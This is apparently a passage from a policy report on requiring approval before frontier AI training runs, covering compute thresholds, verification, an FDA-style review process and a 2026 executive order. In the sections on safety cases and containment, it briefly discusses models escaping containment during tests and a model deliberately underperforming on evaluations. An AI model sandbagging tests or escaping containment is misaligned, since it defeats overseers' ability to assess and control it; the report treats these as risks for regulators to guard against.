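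These projections might understate how many filings an agency would receive. They count only notable models that companies announce, so they omit failed runs and models that labs keep internal, and an approval requirement would cover both. They also count a base model and its later versions as one. Under the median projection, the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year. If that has held since Grok-3's release in February 2025, the largest run of late 2026 would use roughly 7 × 10^27 FLOP, about 70 times the American threshold. A threshold that singled out the largest runs in 2023 would then cover many second-tier runs.

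### What goes into the count

To require approval before training, the rule has to count planned computation. If it counted only computation already used, the run in the worked example would not reach 10^26 until its twenty-ninth day, when the model would be more than four-fifths trained. SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, has usable language covering a person who "has used, or intends to use" the specified amount. A developer could still declare a plan for 9.5 × 10^25 and then exceed it, so the rule also needs to require developers to stop and apply before crossing the threshold.

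The law would also need to specify how to count reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts the original run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. This is sensible because later training can add much of a model's ability. But reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate the model's attempts, at about two operations per active parameter per token. A model with a trillion active parameters that generates 10^13 tokens of attempts uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP on generation alone. The statute should explicitly count this compute, because a developer could otherwise plausibly report only the compute used to adjust the model's weights.

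Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Suppose the trillion-parameter model writes 10^13 tokens of training text for a student model with 10^11 parameters. Training the student takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both the EU and American thresholds. Generating the text takes another 2 × 10^25. The preamble to the EU AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the cumulative total, which would bring the student's total to 2.6 × 10^25, above the EU threshold but well below the American threshold of 10^26.

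The student model's own compute would therefore not trigger a US approval requirement on any reasonable count, even if the model copied much of the larger model's ability. New York's original law addressed this by also covering distilled models below 10^26 FLOP if their own compute cost more than $5 million. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the law defined distillation as training a smaller model "with similar capabilities". This definition excludes a toy model trained on a chatbot's answers, but nobody can apply it with confidence until the smaller model exists. An approval requirement could instead cover distillation above a lower compute figure, perhaps 10^24 FLOP.

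Fine-tuning needs its own rule because someone else may have trained the original model. It typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If the law counts all the computation in a model's history, a small company that adapts an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would need federal approval for even a little fine-tuning. SB 53 appears to avoid this by counting the computing power that the person doing the fine-tuning used or intends to use. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning a covered model, according to a California Assembly analysis. A separate threshold suits an approval requirement better because it exempts small companies that make minor changes but still covers a rich company that uses a lot of compute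 to fine-tune someone else's model.

Developers can also divide the work. One company might train half a model in Texas and the rest in Norway, or have affiliates train components and later join them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning suits scattered sites because the machines need to exchange fewer updates. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capabilities while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components, expanding an existing model and using extra computation when the model answers. To cover the first three, the law would need to add up the computation behind every set of weights in the final model, wherever the chips are and whichever affiliate or contractor runs them. The United States could apply such a rule to its own companies'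 foreign runs, but it would have much less power over an unrelated foreign developer.

Continuous training makes even the start of a run uncertain. A company might train its approved model further every quarter, adding 2 × 10^25 FLOP each time. Counting all computation from the beginning would put every update above 10^26 and require a fresh application each time, while treating each update as a separate run would never require one. The law could instead require a new application once the computation added since the last approval reaches 10^26, in this case in the fifth quarter. Renaming the model or pausing for a week would not reset the count.

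The FRONTIER Act's computing total includes any "substantial modification" to an earlier model, but the Act elsewhere defines that term as a significant change in how a model "is deployed", such as releasing its weights. Releasing weights uses no training computation. To avoid this drafting problem, a law requiring approval before training needs a term for changes to the weights themselves.

### How a fixed threshold ages

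If better methods improve efficiency threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A developer could then use about a ninth of the threshold compute to train a model as capable as one that once needed approval.

A threefold annual gain is close to a well-known central estimate, but the range around that estimate is wide. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That range implies annual gains of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. At those rates, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years.

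Later work suggests that small developers may gain less than these averages imply. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations separately and found that much of the historical gain came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run, and that progress for small models had been far slower. But both studies concern the efficiency of the main training stage, so they do not measure what a developer can gain by distilling a stronger model or by reinforcement learning.

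A fixed threshold thus covers more runs as budgets grow, including some well behind the leaders, and also misses a growing number of dangerous ones as methods improve. Officials with too many applications will want to raise the threshold, while those worried about a particular capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, will want to lower it. The right choice depends on whether a model is dangerous because it is ahead of everyone else's defences or because it has reached a fixed level of ability.

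Existing proposals mostly favour raising the compute threshold or leaving it alone. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department increase the threshold but not reduce it, with a review at least every two years and a wait of at least 180 days before a change takes effect. Even if the department could lower the threshold, the review interval and the wait could together last two and a half years, in which time the required computation would fall more than 13-fold at Ho's central rate. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require Congress to approve a new definition by joint resolution before it took effect. According to the California Assembly, the state's legislature similarly replaced the attorney general's power to adjust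 the scope of SB 53 with annual recommendations to lawmakers.

An approval law could set two compute thresholds that officials adjust separately. Training runs above the higher threshold, now perhaps 10^27 operations, would need full review, and officials could raise that threshold as ordinary commercial runs grew. Developers would file a short notice for runs above the lower threshold, which officials could reduce as efficiency improved. Congress would need to authorize both kinds of adjustment, and reviewing the thresholds every year would fit the evidence better than every two years.

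### Whether compute is the right trigger

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler make the best-known case for using compute. They repeat the familiar points that compute can be estimated early and is roughly linked to capability, and add that outsiders can verify the figure. Like LawAI, they recommend compute as an initial filter, but not as the sole basis for deciding what precautions a model needs. Their argument supports using 10^26 to open a review, but does not justify an agency in refusing a run merely because it is large.

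The exemption for smaller developers is wide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. A university laboratory with 100 of the chips in the worked example would need about 80 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The exemption's breadth remains a strong advantage, though Epoch's projections suggest that more than a few companies will soon exceed 10^26 FLOP.

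Hooker, an AI researcher, argues that the relationship between computation and danger is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The Biden administration implicitly conceded part of this in Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

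Developments since 2024 have strengthened her objection. Models now often work through a problem at length before answering, and this extra computation at inference can improve the answer without changing the weights. *Beyond Training* surveyed the existing threshold regimes in September 2026 and found none that attached a duty to inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes measuring capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. That might rank finished models better, but it would be awkward to use for approval before training, because the developer does not yet know how much computation users will later use on each question, and could change the amount afterwards with a software setting.

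The objection weakens the case for compute as a measure of danger more than as a trigger for review. Regulators would still need to be able to measure any alternative before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Hooker's evidence gives good reason to expect that a compute threshold will miss some dangerous models and trigger some unnecessary reviews, so early review should be quick and other controls should remain in place at release.

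Adding a cost threshold to a FLOP test would weaken the approval requirement over time. Each chip in the worked example performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, this costs $139 million. If the price falls below $1.44, the same run costs less than $100 million and falls outside a law that, like SB 1047, covers only runs that use at least 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million.

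Revenue shows whether a company can afford compliance, which matters for an annual audit. But a revenue threshold would miss a new laboratory with billions from investors and no product, which could train a dangerous model before earning anything. The FRONTIER Act's spending test does not solve this because the company must also meet the revenue threshold. Revenue thresholds also become outdated, a point that Kudon, a critic quoted in Capitol News Illinois' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, made about the Illinois figure. A law requiring approval before training would work better with no revenue test and a lower filing fee for small companies.

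Capability is more promising as a second trigger, measured on the developer's previous model. An agency could require approval for any run above 10^26, and for a run above 10^25 if the developer's earlier model had already reached a specified threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities. The National Security Agency's classified cyber benchmark is one possible test. This rule would cover some efficient runs by experienced laboratories, but not efficient runs by a new company with no earlier model. Developers would also have a reason to test their models less thoroughly unless someone else ran the tests.

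### Checking a declared figure

Before the run, a regulator can ask for the planned parameters, tokens, chips and schedule and check whether they imply the same amount of compute. In the worked example, the model's design and the chips' running time should both give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer declared only 8 × 10^25 but had reserved the entire cluster for 35 days, it would have to explain the remaining third of the capacity. Repeated experiments might account for it, or the chips might be running well below the assumed speed. Officials could check the reservation against contracts for chips and rented computing time, which the developer does not write alone.

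After training starts, inspectors can use power records as a rough check. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the cluster draws 140 megawatts and uses about 117 gigawatt-hours over the run. Power records don't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would also need the scheduling logs that record which job used which chips.

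The strongest check is to repeat a small part of the training. A developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, and an inspector can start from one copy, rerun the training with the recorded data and software, and see whether the result closely matches the next copy. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a more elaborate version in which the chips log evidence of the weights during training. Repeating the training shows that the records describe a real process, but it requires access to the company's most valuable secrets. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department access to code, training data and weights on request, but only as part of its testing programme.

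Outside estimates are too imprecise to replace these records. When a company publishes too little, Epoch AI infers computation from a model's benchmark scores. In Epoch's tests, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the true figure were 10^26, an error of that size would produce an estimate as low as 4.5 × 10^25 or as high as 2.2 × 10^26. Epoch does not use the method for models that reason at length before answering, including many that a regulator would most want to check. A regulator could use a surprisingly good score as grounds for an inspection, but not as proof of a violation.

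To identify a developer that never files, officials would need to know where the large clusters are. S. 5616, a Senate bill from 2024, defined them as data centres with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The cluster in the worked example would have exactly that capacity if each chip had a theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations per second. A cluster 10 per cent smaller, running at the same 40 per cent of its maximum, would fall outside the definition and still complete 10^26 FLOP in about 32 days. To find undeclared runs at the present threshold, a registry would have to cover considerably smaller data centres than S. 5616 did.

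## Designing the review on the model of the FDA's investigational new drug process

A compute threshold determines which training runs need review. The law also has to specify what the developer files, how long officials have to respond, and what happens if they do not. The best-developed American model is the investigational new drug application (IND), which a company files with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug in people. The IND process is a notice-and-wait rule for experiments, so it fits a training run better than the FDA's approval of finished drugs, which most people have in mind when they call for "an FDA for AI".

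### How the FDA reviews a drug trial

The rules are in part 312 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*. They call the company or institution responsible for a trial the sponsor. Its IND has to include:

- a plan for the coming year, with the expected number of patients and any severe risks that animal tests suggest;
- a protocol for each study, covering who may take part, the doses and the monitoring;
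- a description of how the sponsor makes the drug and controls its purity;
- the animal and laboratory results that led the sponsor to conclude that the trial is reasonably safe to begin;
- any earlier experience of the drug in humans.

The sponsor also promises that an institutional review board, an independent ethics panel, will review each study.

The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the IND, or sooner if the agency clears it, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". But the regulations require the FDA's written authorisation before emergency research on patients who cannot give consent may start.

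Trials usually proceed in three phases. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people, Phase 2 up to several hundred, and Phase 3 several hundred to several thousand. The FDA reviews Phase 1 plans mainly for safety, and Phase 2 and 3 plans also for scientific quality. A new study under an existing IND does not require another 30-day wait, and the sponsor may begin once it has submitted the protocol and obtained the ethics panel's approval. During the trial, the sponsor must report serious and unexpected reactions to the drug within 15 days, or within seven if they are fatal or life-threatening.

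A clinical hold delays a proposed trial or suspends one under way. The FDA can impose a hold on a Phase 1 trial if the trial would expose people to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", if the investigators are unqualified, or if the IND contains too little information to assess the risks. The last ground matters most for AI because it lets the agency stop a trial without proving that the drug is dangerous.

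Before ordering a hold, the FDA normally has to try to resolve the problem with the sponsor, and it reports that discussion settles most potential holds. If discussion fails, the agency can impose the hold by telephone and explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the sponsor has responded to every point, the FDA has another 30 days to reply. The trial stays suspended until the agency says it may proceed, even though a new trial may start if the FDA does not respond. A training law needs to specify whether a run may start, and whether a suspended run may resume, when the agency does not respond. Otherwise, a developer could argue that a missed deadline allows its run to resume.

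An IND permits testing but not sale. Under the US Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may introduce a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, and most drugs that enter trials are never approved. In *Clinical development of new drugs for adults and children with cancer, 2010-2020*, Arfè, Narang and colleagues (2023) followed 572 cancer drugs that entered human testing between 2010 and 2015 and estimated that each had a 10.4 per cent chance of FDA approval within ten years. Their data do not show why the others stalled, though they expect that toxicity, weak effects and commercial decisions all contributed. The IND review is a fairly permissive first check, and the trials produce most of the evidence about whether a drug works.

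### How often the FDA orders a hold

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 initial investigational new drug applications and placed 125 of them, or 8.9 per cent, on hold within the first 30 days. Problems with manufacturing and quality control were the most common reason. More than half of the held applications became active within a year. The FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?* says the agency began collecting such data when people affected by rare diseases were concerned that drug development was too slow.

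The FDA puts trials of new kinds of treatment on hold more often. It placed 126 of the 585 cell and gene therapy INDs submitted in 2021–2023, or 22 per cent, on hold in the first 30 days, according to Outsourced Pharma (2024). One hold, on bluebird bio's gene therapy for sickle cell disease, lasted about a year, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*.

Hold rates can also fall quickly. The rate for biological products as a whole dropped from 26 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 8.4 per cent by the third quarter of fiscal 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). The official, Christopher Joneckis, credited earlier meetings with sponsors, new procedures for imposing holds and better training for reviewers.

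An agency reviewing its first AI training runs would be more like the FDA's gene therapy reviewers in 2021 than its drug centre in 2013. Drafters of the law should plan for the agency to put perhaps a fifth of early applications on hold, and should provide for meetings with applicants before they file.

### How the law grew

Before 1938, a company could sell a new drug without consulting any federal agency. Congress was already considering a new law when elixir of sulfanilamide, a drug made with a toxic solvent, killed more than 100 people. In *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* (1956), Smith, then head of the FDA's new drug branch, says the disaster convinced Congress that the law had to cover new drugs. Five years and a day passed between the first bill and the final legislative step, according to Cavers in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*.

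The 1938 Act applied notice-and-wait to drug sales. A company filed evidence that its drug was safe, and the application took effect automatically after a set period unless the government objected. By January 1956, the FDA had received 10,350 applications, of which 7,365 had taken effect. Smith reports that about 1,800 of the others were incomplete and that companies withdrew some 500, or about one in 20 of all applications, usually after the FDA objected to the evidence of safety.

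The second disaster involved thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* ended the system in which applications to sell new drugs took effect automatically. The government now had to approve a drug before a company could sell it, and the company had to show that the drug worked, not only that it was safe. The government had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. For human trials, the amendments allowed regulators to demand animal test results beforehand and directed them to require patients' consent, with limited exceptions.

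Supporters of an AI training rule can point out that drug regulation began with notice-and-wait and that Congress tightened it only after 24 years. Opponents can reply that a light rule may become stricter, since one scandal was enough to turn notice-and-wait into full approval. Each drug law also followed injuries that the public could see and trace to a product, whereas no AI training run has yet caused harm on that scale.

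### Matching a drug trial to a training run

| Drug trial | Equivalent for a training run | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The developer, with its affiliates | A cloud provider may operate the chips, so a contract has to say who is responsible for what |
| Protocol | A training plan giving the FLOP, data, stages, tools and internet access | Developers often adjust their methods during a run |
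| Animal and laboratory tests | Tests of smaller or earlier models | The new model may have abilities that the earlier ones lacked |
| Ethics panel | An independent safety panel | Drug trials have established panels, while AI would need new ones |
| Phases 1 to 3 | Checkpoints at set amounts of computation | Training can continue while testers examine a saved copy |
| Report of a serious reaction | Report of an escape, a theft of weights or an unexpected ability | Seven days is too long if an agent is attacking other systems |
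| Clinical hold | An order to pause the run and secure the saved weights | The developer can resume from the saved copy |
| Approval for sale | Release approval | A training law can leave this to separate legislation |

In one way, a hold is easier to justify in AI than in medicine. When the FDA suspends a trial, patients may lose a treatment that was helping them. When a training run is paused, no patient loses treatment, and the developer loses time and money but keeps the work already done.

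The drug rules on amendments would also suit AI training well. A sponsor must submit significant changes to the FDA before making them, but may act at once to remove an immediate danger and tell the agency afterwards. A training law could require a filing before a developer adds internet access or raises the planned computation by more than, say, a quarter. The developer would only have to record routine changes, such as adjusting the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights).

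### One application from filing to final checkpoint

The developer in the earlier example plans to train a trillion-parameter model on 100,000 chips, using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It wants to start on 1 June and files its application on 1 April. The application contains the training plan, test results from the company's previous model, a forecast of the new model's abilities, and plans for security and containment.

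On 10 April, the reviewers find a weakness in the plan for reinforcement learning, which follows the main training stage. The test environment where the model will practise computer tasks can send some requests to the internet. The company closes that route and files an amendment on 20 April. The 30-day period ends on 1 May without a hold, a month before the chips are available.

The plan sets checkpoints at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP (day 4), 3 × 10^25 (day 9), 6 × 10^25 (day 17) and 1.2 × 10^26 (day 35), each double the computation of the last. Companies have used similar schedules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' own policies typically called for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. An early OpenAI policy required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time "effective" computation doubled, according to a summary titled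 *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Effective computation also counts gains from better methods.

Wider gaps could miss important changes. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation, and argues that the risk could change over a threefold increase or less. Doubling is therefore a cautious choice, though no evidence shows that it is the right one.

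Suppose the company forecast that the model would solve 20 to 35 per cent of a set of hacking tasks at the third checkpoint, and it solves 50 per cent. The company must report this within 24 hours. The agency orders a hold on the reinforcement learning stage, when the model will act with tools, but lets the main stage continue. The FDA can similarly hold only some of the studies under an IND.

The company strengthens its containment, pays an outside team to attack it for a week, and files a full response on day 30. The agency lifts the hold on day 37. Because the main stage ended on day 35, the chips sit idle for about two days, which costs roughly $10 million. After reinforcement learning, the company tests the model once more and files a final report.

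### What a delay costs

If the same 100,000 chips stood idle for the whole 30-day review at a rental price of $2 an hour, the delay would cost:

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days × $2 = $144 million

That is nearly as much as the computation for the main training stage, which costs about $167 million at the same price. A developer that waited to file until its chips were ready would almost double its bill.

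A company can avoid most of this cost by filing early, because its chips can finish another job or serve customers while officials read the application. The remaining cost comes mainly from holds. If the agency held 9 per cent of runs and each hold left the chips idle for 30 days, the average cost would be about $13 million per application. At the gene therapy rate of 22 per cent, it would be about $31 million. These figures exclude the value of a lead over competitors, which a company might consider worth far more than the price of its chips.

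The second FDA deadline, which gives the agency 30 days to answer a response to a hold, suits AI less well because an idle cluster could cost another $144 million in that time. A seven-day limit would reduce the maximum to about $34 million, but only an agency with reviewers already familiar with the run could meet it.

Early filing gives officials the developer's plans weeks sooner, when a leak would help a competitor most. The law would need criminal penalties for disclosure, and the agency would need security good enough to resist foreign intelligence services.

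### What a developer can file before the model exists

The main difficulty with copying the investigational new drug (IND) process is that an AI developer has no model to test before training. A drug sponsor can analyse the drug and test it in animals before the first human trial.

The closest substitute for animal tests is evidence from related models. A developer can train several small models with the planned method, measure how their abilities change with size, and extrapolate to the planned model. It can also submit results from dangerous-capability tests of its latest large model. If that model finds serious software flaws by itself, reviewers should assume that a larger one will do so at least as well.

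Such evidence can mislead, as animal tests can. Arfè and colleagues cite analyses showing that preclinical tests poorly predict a drug's effects in people. Drug regulators cope by starting with few people, watching closely and stopping when something goes wrong. The equivalent for AI is to combine an uncertain forecast with checkpoints. Even an inaccurate forecast can be useful, because a result outside the predicted range shows officials that the developer does not understand its model well enough to continue unchanged.

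The comparison with the FDA process fails if a dangerous ability appears between two checkpoints and the model uses it before anyone tests for it. This risk is probably small during the main training stage, because the model is only predicting text and has no tools. It grows during reinforcement learning, when the model takes actions. Checkpoints should therefore be closer together at that stage, and their spacing should depend on the number of practice tasks as well as FLOP.

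Security and containment plans are easier to check because the systems they describe can exist before the run. Inspectors can try to steal a dummy file of weights. They can also put the developer's most capable existing model in the test environment, tell it to escape, and give it hints. An escape is good reason for a hold, though a failed attempt does not prove that a stronger model would also fail.

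A safety case could tie these materials together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries with dangerous equipment have long used them. For training, the central claim might be that the run will not cause serious harm outside the developer's systems. The developer would have to support several narrower claims:

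1. The model will probably stay within a stated range of abilities.
2. The containment will hold against a model at the top of that range.
3. Tests will detect a model that exceeds the range before it can defeat the containment.
4. Staff will stop the run when the tests require it, even at great expense.

This structure helps reviewers see where to focus. Evidence for the second claim can be fairly strong, because people can test the containment in advance by attacking it. The third claim is the weakest, because it depends on how quickly an ability might appear and on whether the model performs as well as it can in tests. A model that deliberately underperformed would undermine the whole argument.

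Writers on safety cases disagree about whether to apply them as early as training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and its definition of development includes training. The definition used by Feakins and colleagues covers only deployment. Company practice also focuses largely on finished models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal deployment only in some cases. An agency that required safety cases for training now would have few good examples to judge them against, and might receive long documents without enough evidence for their claims.

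The reviewing agency could begin by treating the safety case as a way to organise the evidence, and order a hold only for specific defects. Suitable grounds would be missing information, containment that inspectors had broken, an unexplained difference between forecasts and results, or an unreasonable risk of serious harm to the public. A general finding that the case was "unconvincing" would give the developer little idea of what to fix.

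### Where the comparison with drugs is weak

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that Congress should seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI, but it does not recommend imposing it immediately. It lists urgent first steps and four more that the government should pursue before applying approval to frontier models. It draws on the paper "An FDA for AI?" by Carpenter and Ezell, who are more doubtful. They think simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and the possible harms are so uncertain.

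Drug trials have endpoints, such as whether patients live longer, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent. *Certified Safe* notes that by May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, but the agency can judge those devices against their medical purpose. No trial can show that a frontier model is "effective", and a trial large enough to measure the rate of rare catastrophes would be absurd.

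This objection is strong against copying the FDA's approval for sale but much weaker against copying the IND process. In a Phase 1 review, FDA reviewers ask whether the experiment exposes people to unreasonable risk and whether the sponsor has provided enough information to tell, not whether the drug works. Reviewers can ask the same questions about a training run, though their answers will be less certain.

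Consent is a harder problem, because volunteers in a drug trial know about the risk and agree to take it, while the victims of an AI agent that escapes during training never agreed. The FDA's rules require written authorisation for emergency research without consent, so a strict reading of the analogy would support affirmative approval for training. The best reply is that an understaffed agency would then block every run. A compromise would use notice-and-wait for most covered runs and require written authorisation only where the developer's previous model had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold.

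AI development also moves much faster than drug development. The cancer drugs that won approval in Arfè's sample took a median of 6.1 years from first trial to approval, while the example's main training stage takes 35 days. Early filing could help, and so could the IND's rule on new studies. A developer could obtain clearance for a programme of similar runs, then start each later run after submitting its plan and getting approval from an independent panel. The panel would have to be independent in practice, because members who depended on the developer for their income would provide little protection.

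An AI review would handle far fewer applications than the FDA does. The FDA's drug centre receives about 1,500 initial INDs a year, enough for reviewers to learn what a normal application looks like. Epoch's central projection implies about 70 qualifying models a year from 2027, many of them from the same few companies. Reviewers could get to know each developer well, which would help them spot a misleading plan. But they would also depend on those companies for technical knowledge and perhaps for their next jobs, so the risk of capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates, would be high. Publishing redacted reasons for each hold or clearance would reduce that risk, as would barring reviewers from joining an applicant for a year or two after they leave the agency.

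Capture could also favour the largest developers by keeping new ones out. An established company can show reviewers a previous model, a tested containment system and a record of accurate forecasts, while a new laboratory has none of these. If the agency treats this lack of evidence as insufficient information, it will put newcomers on hold far more often. The agency could reduce this disadvantage by publishing sample applications and giving small developers access to a government test environment.

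#### Wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing

Every review system makes two kinds of error. It stops some runs that would have been harmless and allows some that cause damage. The delay figure gives a rough way to compare them. A 30-day hold costing $144 million is worth imposing if:

reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm > $144 million

If the possible harm is $1 billion, the property-damage figure in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, the hold has to reduce the chance of it by more than 14 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the harm is $100 billion, a reduction of about 0.14 percentage points is enough. Someone who thinks a $100 billion disaster is plausible will therefore accept many unnecessary holds that someone who doubts it would consider wasteful. No current test can determine which probability is right. A fuller calculation would also count the benefits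 people lose when a useful model is delayed.

In 1956, Smith thought that most new drugs would probably have been safe without government control, but that preventing "even rare instances" of injury justified the procedure. He ran that procedure, so he was not neutral. Reviewers also have a reason to be too careful, because the public tends to blame an official for a disaster that followed an approval and seldom notices a good product that arrived late. In AI, fear of losing to China would push the other way. It is unclear which pressure would be stronger, and the answer could change with the administration.

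#### A nuclear comparison

Nuclear licensing is a better model where the danger comes from the facility. A nuclear regulator reviews the plant and its operator because an accident would harm people outside the plant. An AI agency could license a data centre's security and containment for two years and require only a short notice before each run there, which would avoid repeated reviews of the same locks and network barriers. But containment that is adequate for one model may fail against a more capable one, so the licence would have to state the level of capability it covered.

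### Who would do the reviewing

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the natural agency to run the review. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. As of June 2026, Congress had not formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An administration could therefore shrink or reorganise it fairly easily.

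The draft bill that FedScoop describes would give CAISI a statutory basis and authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. That annual sum is less than the cost of leaving one 100,000-chip cluster idle for a month. It would fund voluntary standards, evaluations and monitoring of AI progress, and the draft has no provision for reviewing training applications.

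The agency would not need many reviewers. If 70 applications a year each took five people six weeks, it would need about 46 full-time reviewers. Checkpoint reviews and inspections might double that. Recruiting them would be harder, because they would need to understand frontier training methods, and the companies they reviewed could pay them far more. Filing fees could fund higher salaries if Congress exempted the agency from normal federal pay limits, though relying on fees from a few companies would add to the risk of capture.

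An agency without enough reviewers may also misuse its power to order holds. The Office of Representative Guthrie (2023) published a letter asking the FDA how many cell and gene therapy applications it had held and how long it took to lift the holds. Outsourced Pharma reported that members of Congress had urged the FDA's biologics centre not to use holds to gain more time for review. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* states that the process gives reviewers "little time" to decide. A training law could allow one 15-day extension, with a written reason, so that overworked reviewers would not have to either clear an application without reading it or claim a defect they had not found.

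## How a 30-day early-access window could turn into an approval requirement

Under Executive Order 14409, a developer that volunteers gives officials up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with others. The FDA's 30-day IND clock, by contrast, makes a sponsor wait before starting a trial. To turn the order's early-access period into an approval requirement for training, the government would have to change who must take part, when they file, what triggers the filing, what officials can do in response, and what happens to a company that ignores them.

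### What the order provides

In the order's text, as printed in the Federal Register, the early-access period ends when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public launch may come later. News reports often say instead that officials would see models a month before the public does. A CNN report carried in 10News' *White House to meet with top AI companies*, for example, describes access "up to 30 days before they're released publicly". Developers have no duty to take part, give notice or brief anyone.

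A developer that takes part can ask whether a model "under development" counts as a covered frontier model, give officials access to the model if it does, and work with them to choose the trusted partners. The question about models under development is the order's only link to training, and the developer decides whether and when to ask it.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example trains its trillion-parameter model in June and July and finishes reinforcement learning in September. By then, it would not have had to tell the government anything. If the National Security Agency (NSA) designates the model, the developer might offer 20 days of access and release the model to its partners on day 21, whatever the testers have found. The order does not specify what happens if the testers find something alarming.

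Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the development or release of models. This prevents officials from citing section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but it does not prohibit licensing under other authority, and section 5 expressly preserves the authority that statutes give to departments. Section 5 also denies private parties any right to enforce the order in court, so a company challenging a mandatory rule could not win by showing that the rule contradicts section 3(c). It would have to show that the agency lacked the statutory power to issue the rule or had misused that power.

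The June export letter shows how little protection the disclaimer gives. Commerce sent it ten days after President Trump signed the order, relying on export law. Trump could also sign a new order without the disclaimer, since an executive order doesn't prevent a president from issuing another. Section 3(c) is better read as political evidence, because it shows that Trump, who would have to sign any approval bill before January 2029, chose in June 2026 to distance his review scheme from licensing.

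### How the text changed before signing

The order followed months of reported argument between officials worried about AI-assisted hacking and others worried about regulation, according to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq (2026). In April, Anthropic had released its Mythos model, which could find and exploit serious software flaws, to roughly 50 organisations. OpenAI then announced its own cyber model. According to the analysis, these systems reshaped the administration's policy.

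A mandatory review was reportedly among the options. By 20 May, the plan was a voluntary framework through which developers would tell the government about new releases, according to a readout of the draft described in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days with each model. On 21 May, Trump called off the signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The version he signed on 2 June allowed the government 30 days. The Mondaq analysis calls the shorter period the most significant change in the final text and a compromise between the two camps.

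As far as the reports show, the drafting moved away from approval, so anyone who expects the window to become an approval requirement has to explain what would reverse that. The incidents after the signing, starting with the July breach of Hugging Face, are the obvious possible cause. They made officials more interested in what happens inside laboratories, but so far this has led to demands for faster reporting, not for approval before training.

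### What the agencies delivered in August

The agencies had until 1 August to produce the benchmark and the framework. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Staff went through it with companies the next day.

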